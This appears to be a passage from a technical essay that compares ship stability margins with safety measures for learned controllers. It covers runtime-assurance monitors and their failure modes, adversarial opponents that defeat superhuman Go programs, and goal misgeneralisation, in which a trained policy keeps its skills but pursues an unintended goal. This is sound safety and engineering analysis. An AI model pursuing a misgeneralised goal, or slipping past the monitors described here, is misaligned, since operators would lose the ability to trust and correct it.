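The correction also has to happen quickly. With policy A unchanged, a tilt of 1° doubles about every half second once it starts to grow. After a little over two seconds, even doubled commands can no longer guarantee recovery. Ships have a similar time limit. Some have ducts that let water flow across to an undamaged compartment to reduce the heel, and the IMO allows at most 10 minutes for the water to level out.

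### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA tested adaptation after simulated damage on a modified F-15 fighter with small extra wings ahead of the main ones. A reference model computed how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot. Neural networks then added corrections to the ordinary controller, and their weights $W$ changed in flight by a rule of the form

$$\dot{W} = -G\,(e\,B + L\,|e|\,W),$$

where $e$ is the error between the desired and the actual response, $B$ is the set of inputs to the network, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. The term with $L$ pulls the weights back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit.

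In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported flights in which the software froze one of the aircraft's two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help with roll. A frozen stabilator makes the aircraft roll when the pilot wants only to pitch. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the adaptive networks. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but it also tended to cause oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections added to the motion.

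The result was therefore mixed, which a single value of $s$ for "stabilator frozen" would not show. Adaptation adds another feedback loop, and fast learning can reduce delay margin much as a high gain does. An adaptive system can also make matters worse, as an accident in 1967 had already shown. The adaptive controller of an X-15 rocket plane, which adjusted its own gain, began to oscillate as the pilot recovered from a spin. The oscillation kept the gain from falling, and the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

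### Estimating a new envelope in flight

A damaged aircraft may remain controllable only at certain speeds and bank angles, and the pilot needs to know which. In 2013, Thomas Lombaerts and colleagues at NASA defined the safe manoeuvring envelope as the states that an aircraft can both reach from steady flight and return from. Their method first estimates how the damaged aircraft responds to its controls. It then uses the safe-set calculation from the previous section to find which states the aircraft can reach and which it can return from.

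If a fault halves the pendulum motor's torque, the largest tilt from which even the best possible controller can recover falls from 44.4° to 20.5°, and the hardest knock it can survive falls from 2.5 to 1.2 rad/s. An operator who kept using the old limits would take the pendulum into states from which no controller could recover.

For an aircraft, the calculation is usually too slow to run during an emergency. Ye Zhang, Coen de Visser and colleagues at Delft University of Technology have proposed computing envelopes in advance for many kinds of damage, then having the aircraft retrieve the closest ones and interpolate between them. This gives a result in time, but its accuracy depends on whether the database contains anything like the actual damage. The *Estonia* shows how a set of cases assessed in advance can omit the damage that occurs.

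### Flying without a rotor, walking without a leg

Engineers can test real damage many times on small drones. A quadrotor that loses one of its four rotors can no longer balance all its turning forces. In 2014 Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed that it can still hold its position if the controller stops controlling heading and lets the drone spin. In 2018 Sihao Sun and colleagues removed one rotor from a quadrotor and flew it at more than 9 metres per second in a wind tunnel.

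These controllers relied on external cameras to locate the drone. Sun, Giovanni Cioffi and colleagues did without them in *Autonomous Quadrotor Flight Despite Rotor Failure With Onboard Vision Sensors* (2021). The damaged drone spun at more than 20 radians per second (over three turns a second), which blurred the images from an ordinary camera. An event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, worked better, especially in dim light.

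In this experiment, losing the rotor also degrades the camera, so the faults that the invented index lists in separate rows are not independent. For this drone, "one actuator lost" belongs under "two faults together", where $s$ was zero. The event camera raises $s$ for that row, although an engineer who considered each fault alone might think it an unnecessary expense.

Learning has produced good results on robots that can experiment safely. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to find about 13,000 ways of walking. After damage, the real robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed and used the result to revise its predictions for similar gaits. It found a working gait in under two minutes for each of five kinds of damage, including missing legs. A crawling robot loses little by trying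 a bad gait, but the pendulum would have fallen long before the search ended.

Other learned controllers adapt fast enough for balancing machines. In *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained one network to walk and another to infer the robot's load, friction and similar conditions from the last half second of its movements. The second network needs to identify only how a change affects the robot's movement, not what caused it. However, it learned from a range of conditions chosen for the simulation, so it may infer the wrong conditions from movements caused by a fault outside that range.

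Demonstrations like these show that survival is possible, but calculating an index requires the probability of survival. If a drone survives ten out of ten rotor failures, the 95% lower bound on $s$ is only 0.74. Engineers would need 29 survivals in a row to support $s \ge 0.9$, and they would have to vary the wind, the speed and the moment of failure between flights for the figure to apply beyond the laboratory.

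## Loading limits and monitors that act during operation

Loading cargo, burning fuel and pumping ballast all change a ship's stability, so the officers check each loading condition against the limiting curve that the designers prepared.

### One curve from many criteria

For a given hull, whether a ship meets the general criteria depends only on its draught and the height of its centre of gravity, KG. The limiting curve gives the highest KG that meets all the criteria at each draught. The table extends the earlier calculation for the barge with its deck at 5 metres, which covered only a draught of 2.5 metres, to other draughts.

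| Draught | Weight | KG allowed by minimum metacentric height | Highest KG allowed by all six criteria | Criterion that sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 600 t | 6.16 m | 4.41 m | Angle of the longest righting arm |
| 2.0 m | 800 t | 5.02 m | 4.96 m | Area between 30° and 40° |
| 2.5 m | 1,000 t | 4.43 m | 4.42 m | Area up to 30° |
| 3.0 m | 1,200 t | 4.13 m | 4.01 m | Area up to 40° |
| 3.5 m | 1,400 t | 3.98 m | 3.32 m | Angle of the longest righting arm |

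Four criteria set the limit at different points along this curve, and the officer doesn't need to know which one applies. For a real ship, the designer also includes the weather criterion and the damage index.

To use the curve, the officer multiplies each weight by its height above the keel, adds the products, divides by the total weight and corrects for liquid that can move in the tanks. Suppose the barge weighs 1,000 tonnes with a KG of 4.0 m, and a customer offers cargo whose centre would lie 5.5 m above the keel. Loading 100 tonnes raises KG to 4.14 m and the draught to 2.75 m. The KG limit at that draught is about 4.2 m, so the barge may sail. Loading 200 tonnes would raise KG to 4.25 m, which exceeds the limit of 4.01 m for that load.

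An engineer could draw a similar curve for policy A, with the mass on the rod in place of the draught and a steady push from the wind in place of KG. Suppose the policy must always keep 0.33 J of recoverable energy, the amount left under a push of 1 N·m in the earlier calculation. The highest permitted push is then 1.9 N·m with a mass of 0.8 kg, 1.0 N·m with 1 kg and 0.25 N·m with 1.2 kg. An operator could apply these limits without knowing anything about the network.

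### The master's documents and duties

The approved stability booklet contains the limiting curve, the ship's basic data and worked examples of typical loading conditions. Many ships also carry a stability instrument, or loading computer. The British coastguard agency MCA's *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on Intact Stability* (2023) defines it as hardware and software that the crew can use to check any loading condition against the booklet's requirements. The master must test the program at each annual survey by running at least one approved loading condition.

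IMO's 2008 code warns that meeting the criteria does not make a ship immune to capsizing or relieve the master of responsibility. In bad weather, the master exercises this responsibility mostly by choosing speed and course. IMO's 2007 guidance says that waves from directly astern can make a ship surf and broach if its speed in knots exceeds $1.8\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is its length in metres. For a 100-metre ship, the limit is 18 knots.

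The second generation criteria allow two kinds of restriction for a loading condition that fails the design assessment. Operational limitations confine the ship to certain routes, seasons or wave heights. Operational guidance lists the combinations of speed and course that the crew must avoid in each sea state. IMO rejects a loading condition if the situations to be avoided would take up more than 20% of the ship's operating time, so a designer cannot compensate for a poor ship by prohibiting many situations. A similar cap would suit learned controllers, whose designers could otherwise exclude every difficult condition and still claim that the controller is safe.

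### The *Golden Ray*

On 8 September 2019 the car carrier *Golden Ray* left Brunswick, Georgia, with more than 4,100 vehicles on board. Less than 40 minutes later, during a 68° turn to starboard, it heeled to port, reaching 60° in under a minute. All 24 people on board survived, although four engineers spent nearly 40 hours trapped inside. The ship and cargo losses came to about $200 million.

The US accident investigator, NTSB (2021), found that the chief officer had entered the wrong ballast quantities into the stability program. The ship had less stability than he calculated and did not meet international standards when it sailed. The annual software test would not have caught this mistake, because a correct program gives a wrong answer when the crew enters wrong data. NTSB also blamed the operator for lacking an effective procedure to verify the calculations. Two watertight doors had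 been open for almost two hours, and the water coming through them blocked the engineers' main way out.

On the barge, such an error can escape notice. Suppose the officer's list includes 100 tonnes of ballast half a metre above the keel, but that tank is empty, and the deck cargo 5.5 m up is 100 tonnes heavier than listed in its papers. The listed total weight is still correct, so the draught marks show the expected 2.5 m. But the true KG is 4.5 m instead of 4.0 m, over the limit, and the metacentric height is 0.08 m instead of 0.58 m. In a turn with a radius of 200 metres at 5 metres per second, the barge heels about 13° instead of 3°.

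The crew could still discover the error by timing the barge's roll, which would take about 28 seconds instead of 10.5. They could also repeat the inclining test with the cargo on board, which MCA calls an in-service inclining test.

A controller makes the equivalent mistake when it misjudges its own state. Suppose the pendulum's sensor reads 5° too low. Policy A then pushes back too weakly, and the rod settles at a tilt of 14.7° while the sensor shows 9.7°. Its recoverable energy to that side is 0.44 J, not 0.94 J. The motor's torque provides a check, as the roll period does for a ship. The motor is holding the rod with 2.5 N·m, but a rod at 9.7° would need only 1.7 N·m. A monitor that compared these torques could detect the faulty sensor.

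### How runtime assurance works

Ship officers mostly check stability before they sail. A learned controller's state changes many times a second, so engineers use an automated monitor that checks it during operation and intervenes only when necessary. This approach, called runtime assurance, treats the controller as untrusted. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the common design, called Simplex.

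1. The monitor calculates a quantity $h(x)$ from the current state $x$. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. If policy A serves as the pendulum's backup, a suitable choice is $h = 0.94 - V$, where $V$ is the energy function from the section on the righting-arm curve.
2. When $h$ falls to a chosen buffer $\varepsilon$, a switch disconnects the learned controller.
3. The backup controller takes over. It can be slow or clumsy as long as it reliably keeps the machine safe from any state where the switch might happen.
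4. The learned controller gets control back when a release condition is met, for instance when $V$ has fallen below 0.3 J or a person has checked the machine.

The monitor has to act while a failure can still be avoided. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. If the thresholds for switching controllers and for switching back are the same, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors. A gap between the two thresholds prevents this.

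If the safe region is too complicated to calculate beforehand, the monitor can simulate what the backup controller would do after the learned controller's next command. It allows the command only if the simulation reaches a state known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying in a circle. With longer simulations, the known safe region can be smaller, but errors in the model affect the result more.

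*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In simulations with a group of F-16s, neural networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the machine can follow the last path that passed the checks.

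### How early the monitor must switch

The delays described earlier affect the monitor as well. Suppose the pendulum's motor responds to a movement of the rod after a delay of $\tau$ seconds. In the meantime, the learned controller might push outwards with the motor's full 7 N·m. Let $u$ be its outward torque and $T_A(\theta)$ the restoring torque that policy A would have applied. For outward motion at speed $\omega$, the energy changes at the rate

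$$\dot V = \omega\,\bigl(u + T_A(\theta)\bigr) - 0.5\,\omega^2.$$

The term with $T_A$ appears because $V$ counts on a restoring torque that the motor is not yet providing. With $u = 7$, the highest rate anywhere inside the 0.94 J limit is 13.1 J per second, at a tilt of about 20° and a speed of 1.1 rad/s. The monitor must therefore switch at

$$V_{\text{switch}} = 0.94 - 13.1\,\tau.$$

With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the monitor must switch at 0.68 J, which is 0.26 J below the limit. The learned controller may then lean a stationary rod to only about 30°, although policy A could recover it from 44.4°. A steady push of 1 N·m lowers the limit to 0.33 J, so a monitor that must also allow for this push has to switch at about 0.1 J.

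Policy A acts on old measurements too. At 20 milliseconds, this lag cancels about 60% of the damping from friction, so the rod still recovers but takes longer. Above 33 milliseconds, policy A is unstable near upright, and no threshold can help. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses a related problem by designing a separate backup controller for each sampling period the computer might use.

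The buffer also causes unnecessary interventions. In the earlier example of random buffeting, the rod crossed the 0.94 J limit about once in two months. By the same rough formula, it crosses 0.68 J about 60 times as often, or more than once a day, and policy A takes over each time. In nearly all of these cases, the rod would have stayed up without the intervention.

A weak backup can cause a failure. The best possible controller with this motor can keep an upright rod from falling after a knock of 2 rad/s, but the backup, policy A, fails above about 1.6 rad/s. If the learned controller could survive the 2 rad/s knock, a monitor that hands control to policy A makes the rod fall. The engineer can improve the backup, or let the monitor keep the learned controller running in states the backup can't recover from.

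Better switching rules reduce these losses. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching condition automatically from a proof about the backup controller. They tested this condition on a small electricity grid run by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, and the grid stayed safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural network. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that such rules become too cautious when the proof covers only a small region.

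### Control barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or discards it. A control barrier function lets the monitor make a smaller correction. For a machine that obeys $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter requires every command $u$ to satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Deep inside the safe region the command may reduce $h$ quickly, but close to the edge it may reduce it only slowly, and at the edge not at all. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the inequality gives

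$$h(x(t)) \ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

so a machine that starts inside the region never leaves it. At every step the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one that the learned controller wanted.

This guarantee holds only if every state in the region has a command within the motor's limits that satisfies the inequality. On the pendulum, policy A always gives such a command. The guarantee also depends on the model and the measured state being correct and on the command taking effect at once, so a delay requires a buffer here too.

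Suppose the rod is at 20°, moving outwards at 0.5 rad/s, and the learned policy commands no torque. With $\gamma$ = 2 per second, the filter changes the command to a restoring torque of about 3 N·m, whereas switching to policy A would have applied 5.2 N·m. With $\gamma$ = 6 per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged and would intervene later and harder. The choice of $\gamma$ is a compromise between early, gentle corrections and late, abrupt ones.

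### The aviation standard

Aviation has a standard for this design. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, issued a first version for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe in advance. Its appendices cover a machine-learning autopilot and give an example of timing and latency requirements.

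In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the main rules of the standard, which they helped to draft. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the strictest level of design assurance if a failure of the learned function could destroy the aircraft. Without them, the learned function itself would have to meet that level. The designer must also show that at every operating point, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Wherever either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation. The remaining points form an operating envelope, like the one a limiting curve defines for a ship. The standard prescribes an architecture but leaves the size of the margins to each project.

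According to ASTM, developers can also change the learned function after certification with less new approval work. This is a large advantage for controllers that engineers retrain often.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The best in-service evidence for these monitors comes from aircraft with human pilots. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a terrain map and takes over at the last moment to avoid a collision. On the F-16, the manoeuvre is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up.

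In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g above Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered it, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

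Air Combat Command reports that tests before the system's introduction included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 560 recoveries in situations like those tested.

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers decided that a recovery counts as necessary only if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

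Hobbs and colleagues also describe a setting for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection. An operator of a learned controller would face the same choice between an earlier switch and fewer interruptions, and should be able to make it only if they know how much it reduces safety.

### Learned pilots and learned robots

Test teams have used similar protection for learned pilots. DARPA, the US military research agency, reported in 2024 that learning systems had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software but did not need to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software between flights. At that pace, it could hardly have certified each version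 as a trusted pilot, so the flights depended on protection outside the learned system. There were too few dogfights to estimate reliably how often the software would need intervention in service.

A safety correction can make a robot policy trained by imitation less reliable, because a filter that pushes the arm sideways creates situations that were not in the training data. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), Ralf Römer and colleagues instead made the robot brake along the path its policy had already planned. In tests near people, this achieved up to 68% higher task success than filters that change the path, such as control barrier functions.

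A filter can also improve performance when collisions would otherwise end the task. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to a robot policy that follows written instructions. The obstacle avoidance rate improved by 59%, and task success by 17%. Designers should therefore report task success with and without the filter, and how often it intervened.

Both methods require the locations of obstacles. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy addressed hazards that are hard to describe by position, such as spilling the contents of an open bag. They trained a network to predict future camera observations and calculated a safe set in its internal representation. The resulting filter covers more kinds of failure, but its model is itself a trained network.

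### Does the monitor only move the problem?

Sceptics can object that runtime assurance replaces trust in the learned controller with trust in the monitor's model and sensors. The *Golden Ray* had a limit and a program to check it, but neither helped because the ballast figures were wrong. Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. It must not act if a system it relies on has failed, because it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying inactive avoids a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot unprotected.

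The objection is correct, but the remaining problem is usually smaller. The pendulum's monitor needs only the tilt, the speed and a simple model of the rod, whatever the size of the network, and engineers can test it once and keep it through every retraining. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a Collins Aerospace slide presentation, says that a learned component may still behave in surprising ways but that the architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety, which is true only while the monitor and backup work.

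The monitor helps less if it tends to fail at the same time as the controller. Suppose a learned controller starts to leave its safe set once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup independently fails in one of every 100 such cases. The machine is then lost once every 100,000 hours. But if one in ten of these excursions comes from a sensor fault that also disables the monitor, a loss occurs about every 9,200 hours. Perfecting the monitor's software would extend this only to 10,000 hours, while a separate sensor could restore most of the original benefit.

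The objection is stronger for a robot that relies on cameras. Its monitor may need a second network to find people and obstacles, and in poor light that network can miss the same person the controller misses. Designers can add a sensor that works differently, such as radar, or limit the robot's speed so that it can stop within the distance it sees reliably. The robot also needs a safe state that it can reach without the monitor's sensors if they fail. IMO's code for autonomous ships calls this a fallback state.

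## Why a controller's failures are not fixed by a hull's geometry

The case for judging learned controllers by ship-style margins rests on five premises, all largely true of ships.

1. A few variables describe the danger. For a given hull, draught and the height of the centre of gravity are enough to draw the limiting curve.
2. The restoring curve is smooth, so a few calculated points represent the rest.
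3. The environment does not search for weaknesses. A storm can be severe, but nobody picks its waves to suit the ship.
4. Failure is one recognisable event, a capsize.
5. The ship will right itself tomorrow as it does today, unless someone changes its structure or its load.

Whether these premises hold for a learned controller depends mainly on its inputs. Policies A and B for the example pendulum take a single angle. The premises are much weaker for a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction.

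### Too many variables for a chart

Researchers often test vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Many models complete over 90% of them. But as Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects' starting positions almost unchanged, so a model can score well by memorising movements.

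*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one factor at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction or the noise in the images. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) report results for newer models on the same test. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Tested in | No change | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting |
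|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 2025 | 95 | 4 | 50 | 59 |
| π0 | 2025 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 80 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2025 | 97 | 60 | 37 | 86 |
| ABot-M0 | 2026 | 97 | 66 | 61 | 95 |
| ΔWAM | 2026 | 98 | 61 | 96 | 87 |

All ordinary hulls are weakest in roll, but these models have no common weak axis. A new starting pose almost disables π0 but lowers ΔWAM's score by only two points, and ΔWAM scored lowest, at 58%, when objects were rearranged. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost less than two points under new lighting but completed only 10% of tasks after the camera moved. An operating chart that suits one model could therefore omit the variable that makes another fail.

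Changes of geometry tend to hurt performance most, and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a reason. Many policies express movements in fixed room coordinates, so the same grasp can require very different numbers after a change of viewpoint or pose. A policy that instead used a local frame chosen from the camera image completed 70% of tasks with the camera moved and 66% from new starting poses.

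The weakness also appears on real robots. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a policy succeeded in 11 of 50 trials after the camera was turned by about 13°. In the simulated tests in *RoboLab* (2026), the robot's wrist camera had to stay close to its normal position, while the outside camera could move further.

Light is a less serious problem, but it shows how an operator could limit the wrong variable. When the room dimmed from about 300 lux to 27, the policy that failed with the turned camera still succeeded in 92% of trials, down from 98%. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost arm after a similar drop in light and found that the camera images were barely darker, which may explain the small effect. A limit in lux would restrict the brightness of the room, but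 the policy depends on the brightness of the image, which the camera adjusts automatically. A ship's officer, by contrast, can read the draught directly off the hull.

The broadest of these tests is *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which applies 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths to seven models. The models completed 79 to 97% of tasks without disturbances and 40 to 63% with them. Two models that both scored 95% undisturbed fell to 57% and 50%. The averages include harsh settings, one of which hides 40% of the image, so they are a poor guide to performance in any particular workplace.

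All these figures count unfinished tasks, and most of those failures, such as an arm missing the soup can, would harm nobody, so they are more like a ship arriving late than a capsize. Newer models are also improving. On six real-robot tasks with changed positions, light and backgrounds, *WLA³* (2026) reports 82% success, about 16 points more than the widely used model π0.5. The premise about few variables largely holds for a controller like the pendulum's, because an engineer can list what matters: the mass, the delay, the motor's strength and the disturbing torque.

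### Faults between the tested points

A ship's righting arm depends on the whole underwater volume, so a small change in heel can change it only slightly. The righting-arm curve bends at the angle where the deck edge goes under and stops applying at the angle where a hatch floods, but designers can read both angles off the drawings.

Nothing comparable forces a network's output to be smooth. Suppose training has left policy A with a narrow notch between 21.5° and 22.5° of tilt, where its torque falls from nearly 6 N·m to zero and recovers. An engineer who releases the rod from rest at 5° intervals from 5° to 40° sees it return upright every time, because a rod released at 25° or more gains enough speed to swing through the notch. But a rod released from rest between about 21.7° and 23° settles at 22.3°.

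To rule out a notch, the engineer needs a limit on how steeply the net torque $R$ can change. If its slope never exceeds $L$ and the engineer calculates it at points $\theta_i$ spaced $d$ apart, then at any tilt $\theta$ within $d/2$ of a calculated point,

$$R(\theta) \ge R(\theta_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}Ld.$$

For the original policy A, $L$ is about 9 N·m/rad, so eight points from 5° to 40° are enough to prove that the torque is restoring everywhere from 2.5° to 42.5°. The notched version has a slope of about 700 N·m/rad, which would require points about a third of a degree apart even where the net torque is as large as 2 N·m. At that spacing, one angle needs only a few hundred points, but six state variables would need hundreds of trillions.

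Trained policies do contain such flaws. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2022) shows that training can favour actions that destabilise the machine for some values of its physical parameters, if those actions raise the average reward. The unstable fraction can be too small for ordinary tests to find, as with the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states.

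Image-driven policies can also fail abruptly as a disturbance grows. Zhou and colleagues moved the target object away from its usual place and found that success for two models dropped sharply to zero once the displacement passed a threshold. A stronger model lasted about twice as far. Chen and colleagues found several patterns, which they measured as the share of its undisturbed success that a model keeps:

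- Under motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% at the mildest setting, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest. Another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout.
- When the readings from the robot's own joints became unreliable, TBD-VLA kept an average of 56% over the two milder settings, but 0.5% when the readings disappeared altogether.
- One irrelevant clause added to the instruction left two models with less than 2%. The other five kept 60 to 73%.

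An engineer who tested TBD-VLA only with partly missing joint readings would have had little warning of the collapse. Delay behaves most like a naval quantity, because all seven models got worse as it grew. At the longest delay, they kept between 16 and 45% of their undisturbed success. A delay margin is therefore a better candidate for a minimum value than a score for something like blur tolerance. Some models improved slightly as a disturbance became stronger, but with 200 runs per setting, chance alone can shift a success rate by several points.

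In walking machines, even the path is hard to predict. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shifted the state of simulated bodies by one part in ten thousand and tracked the motion. The disturbed and undisturbed paths converged again for a simple cart and pole, but they separated exponentially for a two-legged walker and a running cheetah under every learning method tested. Separation does not always mean a fall, since a walker can put its foot down a little later and keep walking. But a few calculated trajectories of these machines do not represent nearby ones the way a few points represent a righting-arm curve.

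A frozen network controlling a machine with known equations at least forms a fixed closed loop, so engineers can analyse whole regions of states instead of sampled points. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) works backwards from an obstacle to find every state that might lead a simple ground robot into it. For a policy with a deliberately planted fault, those states included the robot's starting area, so the policy correctly failed the check. A sound policy passed, even on a more realistic model of the robot.

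The amount of computation such proofs need depends heavily on the number of state variables. For their ten-variable drone, Harapanahalli and colleagues reduced the proof for a region to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, corner cases, where a direct method would have needed more than $10^{30}$. The same shortcut would need about a million cases with 20 variables and more than $10^{30}$ with 100. If the policy acts on images, a proof would also need equations for how every possible scene turns into pixels. Existing certificates, such as those of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, assume that the machine's equations are known and that the policy reads the state directly.

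### Opponents that search for the fault

A rare fault matters far more if someone is looking for it. The board game Go provides the clearest evidence, because the best programs play it much better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. The opponent won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that barely searched ahead, and 973 of 1,000 against one that searched 4,096 steps for each move. The same opponent loses to human amateurs, so it did not win by playing well.

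KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the program's training. The retrained version lost only 118 of 2,000 games when it used almost no search, and none of 400 when it used more. After the researchers trained the attacking program further, it began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, the developer's own, trained the Go program on positions from the known attack. It stopped the original opponent completely, but a retrained opponent won up to 92% of games using 8% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, but a new opponent still won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The third switched to a quite different type of network, a vision transformer, which lost 78% of games to an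 adapted opponent.

These defences gave some protection. The opponent that had won 81% of games against the program trained over nine rounds won only 4% when the program searched eight times as far, although another opponent still won 42% against much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a mixed network design that reduced one attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. An opponent trained against that design might do better, as happened with each of the three defences.

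Go should be an easy case because its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and an opponent can make only legal moves. Most of the successful attacks were also variants of a single idea that people quickly learn to counter. The programs still failed, which shows that even superhuman average performance reveals little about the worst case.

The sea does not adapt to a ship, nor the wind to a drone, which helps a great deal. Policy A, for example, can withstand about three times as much torque from a sudden steady push as from one that always comes at the worst moment. Other environments contain people who do adapt. Drivers may discover that a robotaxi always gives way and start cutting in front of it, and a saboteur can try one pattern after another in front of a camera. A margin that assumes chance errors is unreliable against such people. Grushin and colleagues count how many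 random actions a policy can tolerate, whereas the Go opponents led the programs to choose bad moves themselves.

For machines with few state variables, engineers can account for a clever opponent by calculating the safe set as a game. The calculation assumes the worst possible opponent within a stated bound, so no opponent within that bound can do more damage than it allows. This method doesn't extend to Go, because nobody can solve the game, or to controllers that rely on cameras, because nobody has a convincing bound on what an opponent might show them.

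### A firm return to the wrong place

The control margins described so far measure how reliably a machine returns to a set point, not whether that set point is the right one. A hull has only one useful upright position, and the water pushes it back toward the same position its designers intended. A learned policy is trained on examples of success that may fit more than one goal, so it may learn a goal its designers did not intend.

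*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in new conditions. In a failure of capability generalisation, the policy loses its abilities and does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its abilities but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Under the paper's formal definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the policy earns little of the intended reward $R$ and its behaviour is easier to explain as the pursuit of some other reward $R'$ than as a mechanical habit with no goal.

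The best-known example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but generally ran past the coin to the end. They also trained a policy to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of trials. A third policy earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. In a maze with more keys than chests, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

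The same failure in a boat would leave every stability margin unchanged. Suppose a small boat learns to hold its position at a mooring, and a yellow buoy always marks the mooring during training. The policy learns to pull the boat towards the buoy with 100 N for every metre of distance. If someone later moves the buoy 30 metres, into a shipping lane, the boat follows it and holds its position there. Its gain margin, delay margin and region of attraction are the same as before. A steady wind force of 200 N pushes it 2 metres from the buoy. Doubling the gain, which normally improves control if the delay allows it, would reduce that distance to 1 metre but leave the boat in the shipping lane.

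Greater ability can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with an internal model of the world and an internal estimate of reward. If the model of the world improves while the estimate of reward stays wrong, the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

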